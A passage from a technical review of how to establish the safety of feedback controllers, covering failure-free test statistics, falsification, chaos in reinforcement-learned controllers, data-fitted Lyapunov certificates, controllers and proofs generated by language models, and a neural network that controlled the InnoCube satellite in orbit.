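A grid this large can still miss a big region of failures. Suppose the machine fails whenever it starts with one particular variable strictly between two particular neighbouring grid values. That region contains a ninth of all starting states, but none of the ten million runs would start in it. Thirty random starts would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one failure. A bound on how fast V̇ varies can turn a grid of V̇ checks into a proof, but successful runs alone don't provide such a bound.

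### Statistics of failure-free runs

Random tests can support an upper bound on the probability of failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, because ln 20 is about 3. After n runs without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. For three thousand successful runs, that bound is about one in a thousand.

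This formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so the million successful runs of the twelve-variable quadrotor put an upper bound of about three in a million on its failure probability, for starting states drawn the same way as in those runs.

If an engineer draws starts for the clipped loop from between −0.9 and 0.9, every run succeeds and the bound on the failure probability falls towards zero as n grows. But if one start in a thousand lies beyond 1 when the machine is in use, the true failure probability is 0.001 however many tests the engineer runs.

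The runs must also be independent. A thousand successive control steps from one flight are not a thousand independent tests, because each step begins where the last one ended. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only for the software version that engineers tested. Test runs from before a network was retrained therefore don't count for the new version, unless there is reason to think that it is no worse than the old one.

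A controller's test log should also record enough detail to distinguish a run that settled too slowly from one that diverged. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to overrule a self-driving car. In their example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four failures" would hide the difference. They found that conclusions from such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

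### Failure rates too low to measure

The same reasoning gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/T on the hourly failure rate after T hours without a failure. Showing that a controller fails less than once per billion hours would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years.

Some real requirements are this strict. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) write that the most frequently quoted limit is probably one catastrophic failure per billion hours, which they consider reasonable for aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

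Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no practical amount of testing can establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. In their example, a requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average.

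Engineers could fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to the logarithms of these probabilities and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years of testing.

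Engineers could also run tests faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day could meet the same requirement after 1.3 years of testing at a tenth of a second per input. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli did not expect tests to run much faster than the controller.

Finally, three separately written programs could vote on each command, but they may fail on the same inputs because programmers make similar mistakes. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. If failures were independent, and each of the three programs failed on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Because independence can't be assumed, showing that joint failures are rare enough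 would take as much testing as showing the same for a single program.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which update a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without a failure has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 successful hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only a 9 per cent chance of another 10,000. A much stronger conclusion needs strong prior evidence, such as a proof or a long record with similar systems.

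*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), shows how much difference that prior evidence makes. It builds on a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that self-driving cars must travel 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated that the distance falls to 69 million miles if engineers are already 90 per cent confident, from other evidence, that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but rises to 476 million if they are only 10 per cent confident.

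These figures follow from the odds, since 95 per cent confidence means odds of 19 to 1. To reach that, the tests have to roughly double prior odds of 9 to 1, but multiply prior odds of 1 to 9 by 171. In the worst case the method allows, the rest of the prior probability is on death rates just above the human rate, where a dangerous car is hardest to tell from a safe one.

The same study also considered an updated car whose previous version had driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs another 19 million miles if engineers are 99 per cent sure that it is no worse, but 170 million if they are only 80 per cent sure. Teams that often retrain a controller should therefore have good evidence that each update does not make it less safe.

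These problems are not serious for modest targets. If the requirement is one failure per thousand runs, a few thousand tests are enough even without prior evidence. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit and say that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and changes as technology improves.

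Cheap computing has made much longer tests feasible. Ten thousand processors, each simulating a loop 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete three billion hours in under two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the main doubts then concern the software that runs the tests and the rule that decides whether a run has passed. The simulator is another source of doubt. If it omits a cause of failure that occurs once per million hours, three billion simulated hours will not reveal it, even though the true failure rate is at least 1,000 times the target.

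### Searching for failures

Falsification uses an optimiser to search for a run that fails a requirement. The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula from which a computer can calculate a robustness score, the margin by which a run meets the requirement. *RampoNN* (2025) describes the search as finding the starting state and inputs that minimise this score. A run with a negative score is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by repeating the run.

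For the clipped loop, suppose that |x| must stay below 2 for five seconds and that starts range from −0.95 to 1.01. The score is the smallest value of 2 − |x| during the run. It is 1.8 for a start at 0.2, 1.1 at 0.9, and −0.48, a failure, at 1.01. A search that begins at 0.2 and moves in whichever direction lowers the score soon reaches 1.01. Only one start in 600 fails, so random testing would need about 1,800 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure.

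If the same search begins at −0.2, however, the score falls in the other direction, and the search stops at −0.95 with a score of 1.05 without finding a failure. Practical tools therefore restart many times or use optimisers that sometimes accept a worse score. *RampoNN* uses a reachability calculation to discard behaviours that it can prove safe, then searches only the rest. Researchers have also begun to use language models to propose tests, as in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

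Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures, because a failure that takes a single moderate gust is more worrying than one that takes a hundred extreme gusts in a row. It uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent to choose the most probable combination of gusts, sensor noise and other disturbances it can find that makes the system fail.

An unsuccessful search does not give a bound like 3/n, because the optimiser chose the runs instead of sampling them from the conditions of use. Its value as evidence depends on how reliably the tool finds failures that exist, which varies greatly between tools. In a comparison in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), every tool with a reported result on the easy benchmark CC1 found a violation in all ten attempts. On the harder CC4, five tools succeeded in 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 of the ten attempts.

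A tool that finds a certain kind of failure in one attempt out of ten has a 35 per cent chance of missing it in ten attempts. For a tool that succeeds seven times out of ten, the chance is about six in a million. Engineers can estimate a tool's success rate by planting faults in the controller and counting how many it finds, though real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

The search also checks only the requirement that someone wrote down, so a search for states above 2 will not report a motor that overheats. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) makes this point about established tools such as S-TaLiRo and Breach, which need a formal specification from the user.

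### Chaos in trained controllers

A controller can score well in tests even when nobody can predict its individual runs. The standard measure of this unpredictability is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. A tiny difference between them changes roughly as e^(λt), so nearby runs converge if λ is negative and separate if it is positive. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls 1/λ the Lyapunov time and treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions become meaningless. If λ is positive but the motion stays in a bounded region, the system is chaotic.

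Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for controllers trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. The controllers performed seven simulated tasks, from moving a point mass to making a two-legged walker run. For each controller, Young and Pugeault displaced the starting state by 0.0001 in every direction and tracked the differences over 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps to keep them small. They repeated the measurement from 20 starting states.

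On the point mass and the cart-pole, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents. Dreamer V3's were slightly positive, and its cart-pole kept moving around the target instead of settling. On the walker and a simulated running cheetah, every algorithm produced chaos. The same machines had an exponent of zero without a controller, so the chaos came from the trained controllers.

Dreamer V3's walking controller scored 949 out of 1,000 points with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.16 per step. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in 57 steps. In another test, changing the walker's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to visibly different motion after about 50 steps, and some runs then scored much lower than others, which an average score would not show.

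An invariant set or a barrier certificate can prove safety even when the closed loop is chaotic, although chaos rules out convergence to an equilibrium or a regular gait. Young and Pugeault therefore go too far in concluding that with such controllers "safe and reliable behaviour cannot be guaranteed". The rounded loop, for example, multiplies small differences by 1.1 at each step, so its Lyapunov exponent is ln 1.1, about 0.095, yet a one-line proof shows that its error stays within 0.5 forever.

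Chaos weakens the inference from tested states to their neighbours. With a Lyapunov exponent of 0.16, two runs must start within about 0.00000001 of each other to stay within 0.1 for 100 steps, and that spacing is too fine for any practical grid. The 3/n bound is unaffected because it does not assume that nearby starts behave alike.

Two training methods have reduced the exponents. In the same 2024 paper, Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with an added penalty for disagreement among its predictions of the same future. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) instead trained each finished controller further to follow its own best recorded run. The first three rows below come from the 2024 paper and the others from *GIFT*, which also used the PPO algorithm.

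| Task | Algorithm | Score before | Score after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Dreamer V3 | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Cart-pole balance | Dreamer V3 | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| Walker, walking | Dreamer V3 | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Walker, walking | SAC | 976 | 974 | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| Humanoid, walking | SAC | 920 | 940 | 0.192 | 0.003 |
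| Walker, walking | PPO | 961 | 904 | 0.046 | 0.053 |

*GIFT* reports that exponents fell by about a factor of ten for both SAC and PPO. Its figures support this for SAC, whose exponents fell by factors of 8 to 56. PPO's fell by a factor of three at most, and on one task the exponent rose. Every exponent in *GIFT* remained positive, so none of these controllers converges. But the humanoid's exponent was 0.0034 per step before rounding. At that rate, a small difference grows only about 30-fold in a 1,000-step run, which may be acceptable.

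A small exponent does not mean that a controller works, because a robot that has fallen over and lies still is not very sensitive to its starting position. PPO's humanoid controller had an exponent of only 0.012 before the extra training, but it scored 28 out of 1,000 for walking.

### Certificates fitted to recorded runs

Some researchers fit a Lyapunov function to simulated or recorded runs, which requires no equations for the machine. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020), Boffi, Tu and colleagues draw n starting states at random, record a run from each, and look for a function V that decreases along all of them by at least a set margin γ. They then bound the probability that V fails to decrease somewhere along a new run.

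This bound is weaker than 3/n because the computer fitted V to the data. If V has k adjustable parameters, the bound is proportional to k/(γ²n), apart from factors that grow slowly with n. With ten times as many parameters, the same bound therefore requires roughly ten times as many runs.

The result assumes that the starts are independent, that the full state is recorded without noise, and that every run stays in a bounded region, so it can't prove that runs stay bounded. To show that V decreases at every state outside a small ball around the equilibrium, Boffi and colleagues also assume incremental stability, meaning that runs that start close together stay close together. A chaotic controller violates this assumption.

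The number of runs needed also grows steeply with the number of state variables. In one case that Boffi and colleagues work out, the number is proportional to 1/ζ²ᵖ, where ζ is the radius of the excluded ball and p is the number of state variables. Halving the radius takes 16 times as many runs with two variables and about 17 million times as many with twelve.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that recovers its stance after a random push. Training used 50,000 runs, and the Lyapunov function V was then checked on 10,000 new ones. With 99 per cent confidence, V fails to decrease at some step in at most 1.11 per cent of runs (the median bound over 30 repetitions). This is a bound on failures of V, not on falls, since the robot may recover even if V briefly rises.

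Counting falls is more informative than a fitted V about whether the robot falls. If the robot had stayed upright in all 10,000 test runs, that alone would have put the probability of a fall below about 0.05 per cent with the same confidence. A fitted V is more useful for other purposes. Boffi and colleagues, for example, used one to build a pendulum controller that adapted to unknown disturbances.

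*Nonlinear Trajectory-Based Region of Attraction Estimation for Aircraft Dynamics Analysis* (Lai, Cunis and Burlion, 2021) fits a region of attraction to 8,565 simulated runs of a small-scale NASA aircraft model with fixed elevator and thrust. The paper responds to the limits of random simulation, which can miss nonlinear behaviour such as the F/A-18's loss-of-control mode. For each successful run, it sums the squared distance from the equilibrium over time, as in the converse theorems, then fits a polynomial to the logarithm of the totals.

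The fitted region was meant to exclude every start that led to divergence, but it contained 261 of the 7,225 starts known to diverge, or 3.6 per cent. A proved region of attraction could not contain any such starts. Some starts at extreme angles also converged in simulation, though a real aircraft might not recover from them. Lai and colleagues suggest this is because their model covers only pitching and forward motion, whereas a stalled aircraft also rolls.

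### An airliner's altitude record

Shen applied a similar idea to a real flight. In March 2024 a Scandinavian Airlines aircraft met severe turbulence over Greenland, shut down an engine and lost altitude. Shen took the public altitude record, sampled it every 30 seconds, and trained a network to find a quadratic V of the altitude error e and its rate of change ė. For a normal part of the flight, the result was

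V = 0.2425e² − 0.0268eė + 0.4804ė², with V̇ ≤ 4.8871.

Shen concludes that the aircraft was input-to-state stable during this period. But a condition with no decay term does not prove stability, because it lets V grow forever. For example, an altitude error of e = 4√t satisfies the condition at every moment, since V̇ never exceeds 3.88. Yet that error reaches 40 after 100 units of time and 400 after 10,000.

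The condition also does not separate good records from bad ones, because Shen sets the constant afterwards as the smallest number that covers every sample, and any finite record has such a number. In the clipped loop with V = x², the diverging run from 1.01 satisfies V̇ ≤ 4 until x reaches 2, so this method would accept it as stable.

The network's weights diverged for the part of the flight when the aircraft lost altitude, and Shen reports that no certificate could be found. But V = e² + ė² meets Shen's criterion for a certificate in that part of the flight too, with a large enough constant. The failure to find one therefore reflects the training procedure and is not evidence about the aircraft. The sampling is also too coarse to show oscillations with a period shorter than a minute.

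Adding a decay term would make the condition meaningful, because the error would stay bounded if V̇ ≤ −αV + ε held at all times. But a finite record can also satisfy this condition if the analyst picks ε afterwards. The analyst would have to fix α and ε in advance and then count how many new flights violate the condition. Each flight counts as only one run, and one success rules out only failure probabilities above 95 per cent.

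## Controllers and proofs written by language models

Language models can write controllers and proofs about them. In the methods below, the model finishes its work before the machine runs, and an ordinary program or a set of gains then controls the machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the strongest guarantees to this arrangement because engineers can verify the result with classical methods before deployment. Often nobody has verified it, and the only evidence for a program is the tests used to select it.

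### Searching for a program

*Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search* (Bosio and Mueller, 2024) took a search method that had already produced new results in mathematics and applied it to control.

1. The engineer supplies a description of the task, a trivial starting program and a function that scores programs in simulation.
2. The language model receives two of the best programs so far and writes one that should improve on them.
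3. The simulator runs the new program in closed loop and adds up its rewards.
4. The search discards poor programs and stores good ones for later prompts.

Ten populations of programs evolve separately, and occasionally the best programs from the stronger populations replace the weaker ones. A run produced about 10,000 programs and took around ten hours on one graphics processor.

In the first task, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it upright. If θ is the angle from upright and u is the torque, each step earns 1 − |θ|/π − 0.1|u|, plus 1 if the pendulum is within 0.5 radians of upright. Bosio and Mueller arrived at this reward by trial and error. A balanced pendulum earns about 2 per step, and one hanging still earns 0. One that spins steadily averages about 0.66 before the torque penalty, and the search often produced programs that spun the pendulum this way.

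The best program is a few lines long. Within 0.5 radians of upright, it commands a torque of −5θ − 0.9θ̇, clipped to the motor's range. Elsewhere it applies full torque in the direction the pendulum is already moving, which adds energy on each swing.

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the search on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state variables and four possible commands. The language model was GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. Each program's score was its average reward over ten episodes, and an episode counted as a success if it earned at least 200 points. The baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

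| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO | – | 214 | 60% |

EvoEngineer did better than the other two because its prompts included episode statistics, descriptions of failures and hints about the task. Its longer run produced a 59-line program that succeeded more often than PPO but earned a much lower average reward. If the success rates come from ten episodes, as the scores do, the program succeeded seven times and PPO six.

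The averages also suggest the two controllers failed in different ways. If successful episodes averaged 240 points for both, failed episodes averaged −81 for the evolved program and 175 for PPO. A crash subtracts 100 points, so PPO's failures may have been mostly inefficient landings, while many of the evolved program's were probably crashes. This weakens the paper's claim that the evolved code is more reliable on "safety-critical metrics".

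The search ran programs in a sandbox with restricted functions to protect the computer. It gave the lowest score to any program that crashed or returned an invalid command, which weeded out broken code. Neither safety measure is evidence that the spacecraft lands safely.

### Tests that chose the controller

Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs that each succeed in half of all episodes, and scores each on ten random episodes. About ten programs will succeed in all ten by luck, and the search will pick one of those. Ten successes out of ten would support 95 per cent confidence that a program chosen in advance fails at most 26 per cent of the time, but the program selected here fails 50 per cent of the time.

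If the search tests every program on fresh random episodes, the bound on failure probability can be corrected for the number of programs tried, N. After n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent bound rises from about 3/n to ln(20N)/n. For 10,000 programs that is 12.2/n, so the selected program needs about four times as many successful runs for the same bound. The correction does not hold if the search reuses episodes, because later programs can adapt to them. EvoEngineer's prompts make such adaptation easier by telling the model how earlier programs failed.

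Held-out tests restore the simpler bound. The engineer freezes the program, draws starting states that the search never used, and runs the tests once. If all 300 tests succeed, the failure probability would be below about 1 per cent, and 300 is few compared with the roughly 2,000 episodes used in the longer LunarLander search. If the program fails and the engineer resumes the search, the next version needs new tests. Held-out runs in the same simulator can't reveal that a program exploits the simulator's errors, so some tests should use a different simulator or vary quantities such as mass, friction and delay.

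Bosio and Mueller came close to this in their second task, in which a moving cup has to catch a ball on a string. They ran the best program from 10,000 random ball positions and saw in videos that the ball often hit the side of the cup. They added two lines that lower the cup when the ball swings above it, then repeated the same 10,000 episodes, and the number of missed catches fell considerably. Selection barely affects the result because there were only two versions to choose between.

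### Analysing generated code afterwards

Good test scores do not establish stability. In *Lyapunov Stability Analysis of a Generated UAV Controller* (*Electronics*), Carr, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) looked for a stability proof for a drone controller after a language-model search had produced it. Their analysis had four steps.

1. Linearise the closed loop numerically around hover, which gives a matrix A that maps each small deviation x to the next, x⁺ = Ax.
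2. Check that every eigenvalue of A lies inside the unit circle, meaning that its magnitude is below 1.
3. Choose a positive definite Q, solve AᵀPA − P = −Q for P, and check that P is positive definite too.
4. Evaluate V = xᵀPx along logs of the drone following a path, with x now the tracking error.

The controller passed the checks near hover. Under the linear model, V falls by xᵀQx at every step. If the true closed loop is smooth near hover, the modelled drone therefore converges from some neighbourhood of hover, but the size of that neighbourhood is unknown, as with any linearisation. The third step provides the function V but adds no independent evidence of stability, because a positive definite P exists exactly when the second step succeeds.

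Generated code tends to contain many "if" statements, so its smoothness needs checking. For example, a program might control the machine x⁺ = 1.1x + u by commanding −0.6x, except when |x| is below 0.01, where it commands zero. An engineer who linearises by displacing x by 0.1 finds x⁺ = 0.5x and concludes that the loop is stable. Inside the dead band, however, the loop is x⁺ = 1.1x, so small errors grow until they leave the band. The errors stay tiny, which may be harmless, but they do not converge to zero as claimed. The state must also include any values that the program stores between steps, such as an accumulated error.

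The logs add information about behaviour away from hover, but they do not enlarge the proved region. V need not fall while a drone follows a moving target. In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + d, a steady disturbance d = 0.1 holds x at 0.2, so V stops falling although the loop is stable. A flight during which V falls is evidence only about the states it visited. To connect the logs to the proof, an engineer would have to prove a region V ≤ c for the nonlinear model and then check whether the logged flights stayed inside it.

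Carr and colleagues also used average and maximum values of V to compare the generated controller with three conventional designs. Such a comparison is fair only if V uses the same P for every controller. With Q = 1, the loops x⁺ = 0.5x and x⁺ = 0.9x have P = 1.33 and P = 5.26, so V is about four times as large in the second loop for the same error.

### Checking the pendulum program

Bosio and Mueller remark that a local stability analysis of their pendulum program would be trivial, but they did not carry it out. It takes a few lines. Their pendulum obeys θ̈ = 19.62 sin θ − 0.4θ̇ + u, and they put the motor's maximum torque at one sixth of what would hold the pendulum horizontal, which is 3.27 in these units. Multiplying the program's command by 3.27 and linearising gives

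θ̈ = (19.62 − 5 × 3.27)θ − (0.4 + 0.9 × 3.27)θ̇ = 3.27θ − 3.34θ̇.

The coefficient of θ is positive, so gravity overcomes the motor. One eigenvalue is 0.79 per second, so a small lean doubles about every 0.9 seconds.

In general, this program can hold the pendulum upright only if the maximum torque is more than one fifth of the horizontal-lift torque. The pendulum settles upright in Bosio and Mueller's simulation, so the simulated motor was presumably stronger than they state. If its maximum torque were 0.21 of the horizontal-lift torque, for example, a 5 per cent loss of torque would leave it too weak to balance the pendulum, and a high score in the simulator would not reveal how small that margin was.

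Even a successful local analysis would not cover the swing-up, in which the pendulum must arrive near the top slowly enough for the motor to stabilize it. The controller also cannot bring the pendulum upright from every starting state. If the pendulum hangs exactly still, the code commands zero torque because the speed is zero, so the pendulum stays there. Random tests would almost never start in that state, and in practice any nudge would move the pendulum out of it.

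### Designs that come with a proof

A language model can also set up a problem whose solution includes a certificate. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a system, S2C, described in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*. The H-infinity norm of a linear closed loop is the largest factor by which the loop can amplify a disturbance, measured by total energy. H-infinity synthesis is the search for a controller that keeps this factor below a chosen γ.

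For example, take ẋ = x + u + w, where w is a disturbance, and the controller u = −3x. The closed loop is ẋ = −2x + w, and V = x² changes at the rate

V̇ = ½w² − 2x² − ½(2x − w)² ≤ ½w² − 2x².

Without a disturbance, V falls, so the loop is stable. If the system starts from rest, adding up the inequality over time shows that the total of x² is at most a quarter of the total of w², so the amplification factor is at most ½. For larger linear systems, a semidefinite program finds the controller and a quadratic V together.

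In S2C, one language-model agent turns a written request into numerical targets, and another sets up the semidefinite program for a conventional solver. A third tests the result, a fourth revises the targets if the design misses them, and a fifth writes the code. The guarantee comes from the mathematics and does not depend on the language model's judgement.

Li and colleagues tested S2C on 14 linear plants (the machines to be controlled). The full version found a stabilising controller for all 14. Its success rate fell to 86 per cent without a rule that stops γ from becoming so small that the transient response worsens, and a single attempt at minimising γ succeeded on 57 per cent.

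The 100 per cent success rate is less impressive than it sounds. To succeed, a controller only has to give the closed loop eigenvalues with negative real parts, and the paper lists 12 of the 14 plants as stable before any control. Going by that list, a controller that did nothing would score 86 per cent.

Four of the plants are also discrete-time models, which S2C converts to continuous time before checking stability. A controller that stabilizes the converted model may not stabilize the original. For example, x⁺ = 0.5x + u converts to ẋ = −0.67x + 1.33u. The controller u = −3x makes the converted loop decay quickly, but it turns the original into x⁺ = −2.5x, which diverges.

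A worked example shows that a certified design can fail to meet the user's requirements. The user asked for less than 10 per cent overshoot, as a high priority, and for settling within about 16 seconds. Over six rounds, the overshoot fell from 94 to 34 per cent and the settling time from 18.6 to 15.9 seconds. The language model, GPT-5, then correctly identified that the method cannot constrain overshoot and recommended stopping.

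In the same example, the semidefinite program was supposed to guarantee a decay rate of at least 0.244, but the first design's rate was only 0.21, even though no agent had yet relaxed the targets. Either the solver never received that constraint or its answer violated it. Substituting the answer back into the inequalities would have exposed the problem, but S2C's eigenvalue check tests only whether the rate is positive.

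S2C's tests use the same 50 random starts in every round, so they also have the selection problem, though this matters less for a linear model with a proof. A larger limitation is that the model has no actuator limits. The certificate for the example above covers every start, but with the motor limited to ±1, the system would diverge from any start beyond 1, as the clipped loop does.

### Certificates proposed by a language model

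For nonlinear systems, a language model can propose the certificate itself, which other programs then check. Taheri and colleagues tested this approach on BarrierBench, their set of 100 barrier certificate problems, 68 of which also required a controller. Their system checks each proposal at 5,000 sample points and sends those that pass to a satisfiability solver. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41 problems with one prompt and no feedback, and 90 with feedback from the solver and examples of similar solved problems.

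*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) added the proof checker Lean. When the solver can't settle a condition, a language model writes a proof in Lean and revises it in response to error messages. The model can write only the proof, not the statement being proved, and an audit rejects unfinished steps and extra assumptions, so the model can't succeed by proving something easier.

One of their examples is the system

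ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀, ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁.

The system starts within 0.6 of the origin, must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2), and allows commands between −1 and 1. The language model proposed u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²) and a barrier equivalent to B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. Solvers quickly proved that the commands stay within their limits and that B has the right sign on the starting and forbidden sets. The remaining condition, that B falls everywhere on the circle B = 0, contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver ran out of time.

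Lean accepted the model's third attempt at a proof. On the circle, B falls at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) − (1.4 − 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The product x₁x₂ is at most ½, so the third term subtracts at most 0.7. The last term is never negative. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.3, and the system can't leave the circle. This system is easier to control than many real machines because a separate command acts on each state variable.

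LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 benchmark problems, which cover stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. Its success rate was highest on problems from earlier papers (66 of 80) and lowest on new ones (8 of 14). It verified 57 problems with only the solver and 60 with only Lean.

Cao and colleagues then ran each checker on the same 81 certificates. The combined method had already verified all of them, so its score of 81 out of 81 is not independent evidence. Even with 15 minutes for each condition, the solver alone verified 59, and the 22 it left unresolved were all for non-polynomial systems. Lean alone verified 64. The comparison shows that solvers and Lean fail on different problems.

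Solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions in the 81 certificates, and Lean settled the other 43. An error in a solver could therefore invalidate a certificate, whereas the Lean proofs depend on a small checking program.

On 51 of the problems, five existing methods together verified 19 certificates under their own rules, which sometimes exclude a ball around the equilibrium or tolerate small numerical violations. Only 11 of those certificates passed when Cao and colleagues applied the exact conditions. LLM2Cert verified certificates for 40 of the 51 problems.

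### Whether readable code is easier to certify

Guo and colleagues argue that engineers can audit and certify a 59-line program in ways that are impossible for a network with about 10,000 parameters. The difficulty of verifying neural networks also motivates *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, which gives the language model visual feedback on how its programs behave. The argument has some merit, because the pendulum program has five simple pieces, counting the clipped commands separately, and a verifier can examine each in turn. A ReLU network the size of the PPO network can have vastly more pieces.

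But a stability proof also depends on the machine's equations, which a readable program neither simplifies nor supplies where they are missing. Thresholds in a program also make its command jump, so the proof has to cover the motion on both sides of each threshold and along it. Neural controllers can be certified too. Yang, Dai and colleagues used α,β-CROWN to verify one for the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables.

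Reading the code helps engineers find things to investigate. In the simplified LunarLander program that Guo and colleagues print, the high-altitude rules fire the main engine during a fast descent before they correct any tilt. That engine pushes the craft in the direction the craft is pointing, so firing it during a bad tilt could make matters worse. Only analysis or a targeted test can show whether the craft ever gets into that state.

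People can also introduce errors when they restate a program as a formula. Bosio and Mueller's formula for their pendulum program is missing a minus sign, so it would push the pendulum away from upright. Their simplified version of the ball-in-cup program raises the cup when the ball is below 0.2, but the code does so when the ball is below −0.2. A certificate for either formula would not apply to the controller that passed the tests.

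Neither paper verified a program or measured how long verification would take. A fair experiment would train a network and evolve a program for the same machine, match their performance, and compare the regions that the same verifier could prove for each in the same time. LLM2Cert's results are the closest evidence so far, but they favour short formulas over neural networks mainly as certificates. Whether the controller must also be readable remains open.

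## Trials on real hardware and limits enforced at run time

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned a satellite in orbit and held it within 1° of its target. Nobody had proved that the satellite would settle there under the network's control. The engineers relied on simulation and on a safeguard that would switch the network off if the satellite exceeded fixed limits.

### A neural network in orbit

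The satellite, InnoCube, weighs 4.2 kilograms and turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained the network by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Once per second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds at the last two steps, and outputs a torque for each wheel.

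The simulated physics changed from run to run so that the network would not depend on exact values. The satellite's moments of inertia, which measure how hard it is to turn, varied by up to 15 per cent on each axis, and the simulated sensor noise was 20 per cent stronger than the team had measured in a vacuum chamber. A certificate can cover every model in a range, whereas training samples only some of them.

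Before the first test, the operators capped the satellite's reaction wheels at 1,000 rpm on two axes and 500 rpm on the third, although the network had trained with wheels that could reach 16,400 rpm. The network still turned the satellite through about 149°. By 114 seconds after the start, the error on every axis had settled below 1°, and it stayed there for the remaining 276 seconds of the record. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) announced the test as a world first.

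These errors are relative to the satellite's own gyroscopes, because InnoCube has no star tracker or other precise outside reference. Djebko and colleagues call the figures conservative because they include gyroscope noise and bias. This is true of noise but not of bias, because the same gyroscopes are used both to control the satellite and to measure the error. A constant bias of 0.01° per second would turn the satellite 2.8° off target in 276 seconds while the recorded error stayed near zero.

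The wheels behaved differently in orbit than in the simulator. After power-up, each one failed to respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Near zero speed they sometimes stopped responding for several seconds, and the measured speed could jump by 185 rpm while the satellite's motion did not change. The satellite was also more magnetic than expected, and only one of its two sets of magnetic coils was available to cancel this.

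The network kept working through all of this without retraining, partly because a satellite merely drifts while its wheels apply no torque. With no control input, the unstable machine ẋ = x + u from the clipped loop would multiply any error by almost 500 million in 20 seconds.

### Later manoeuvres and the ordinary controller

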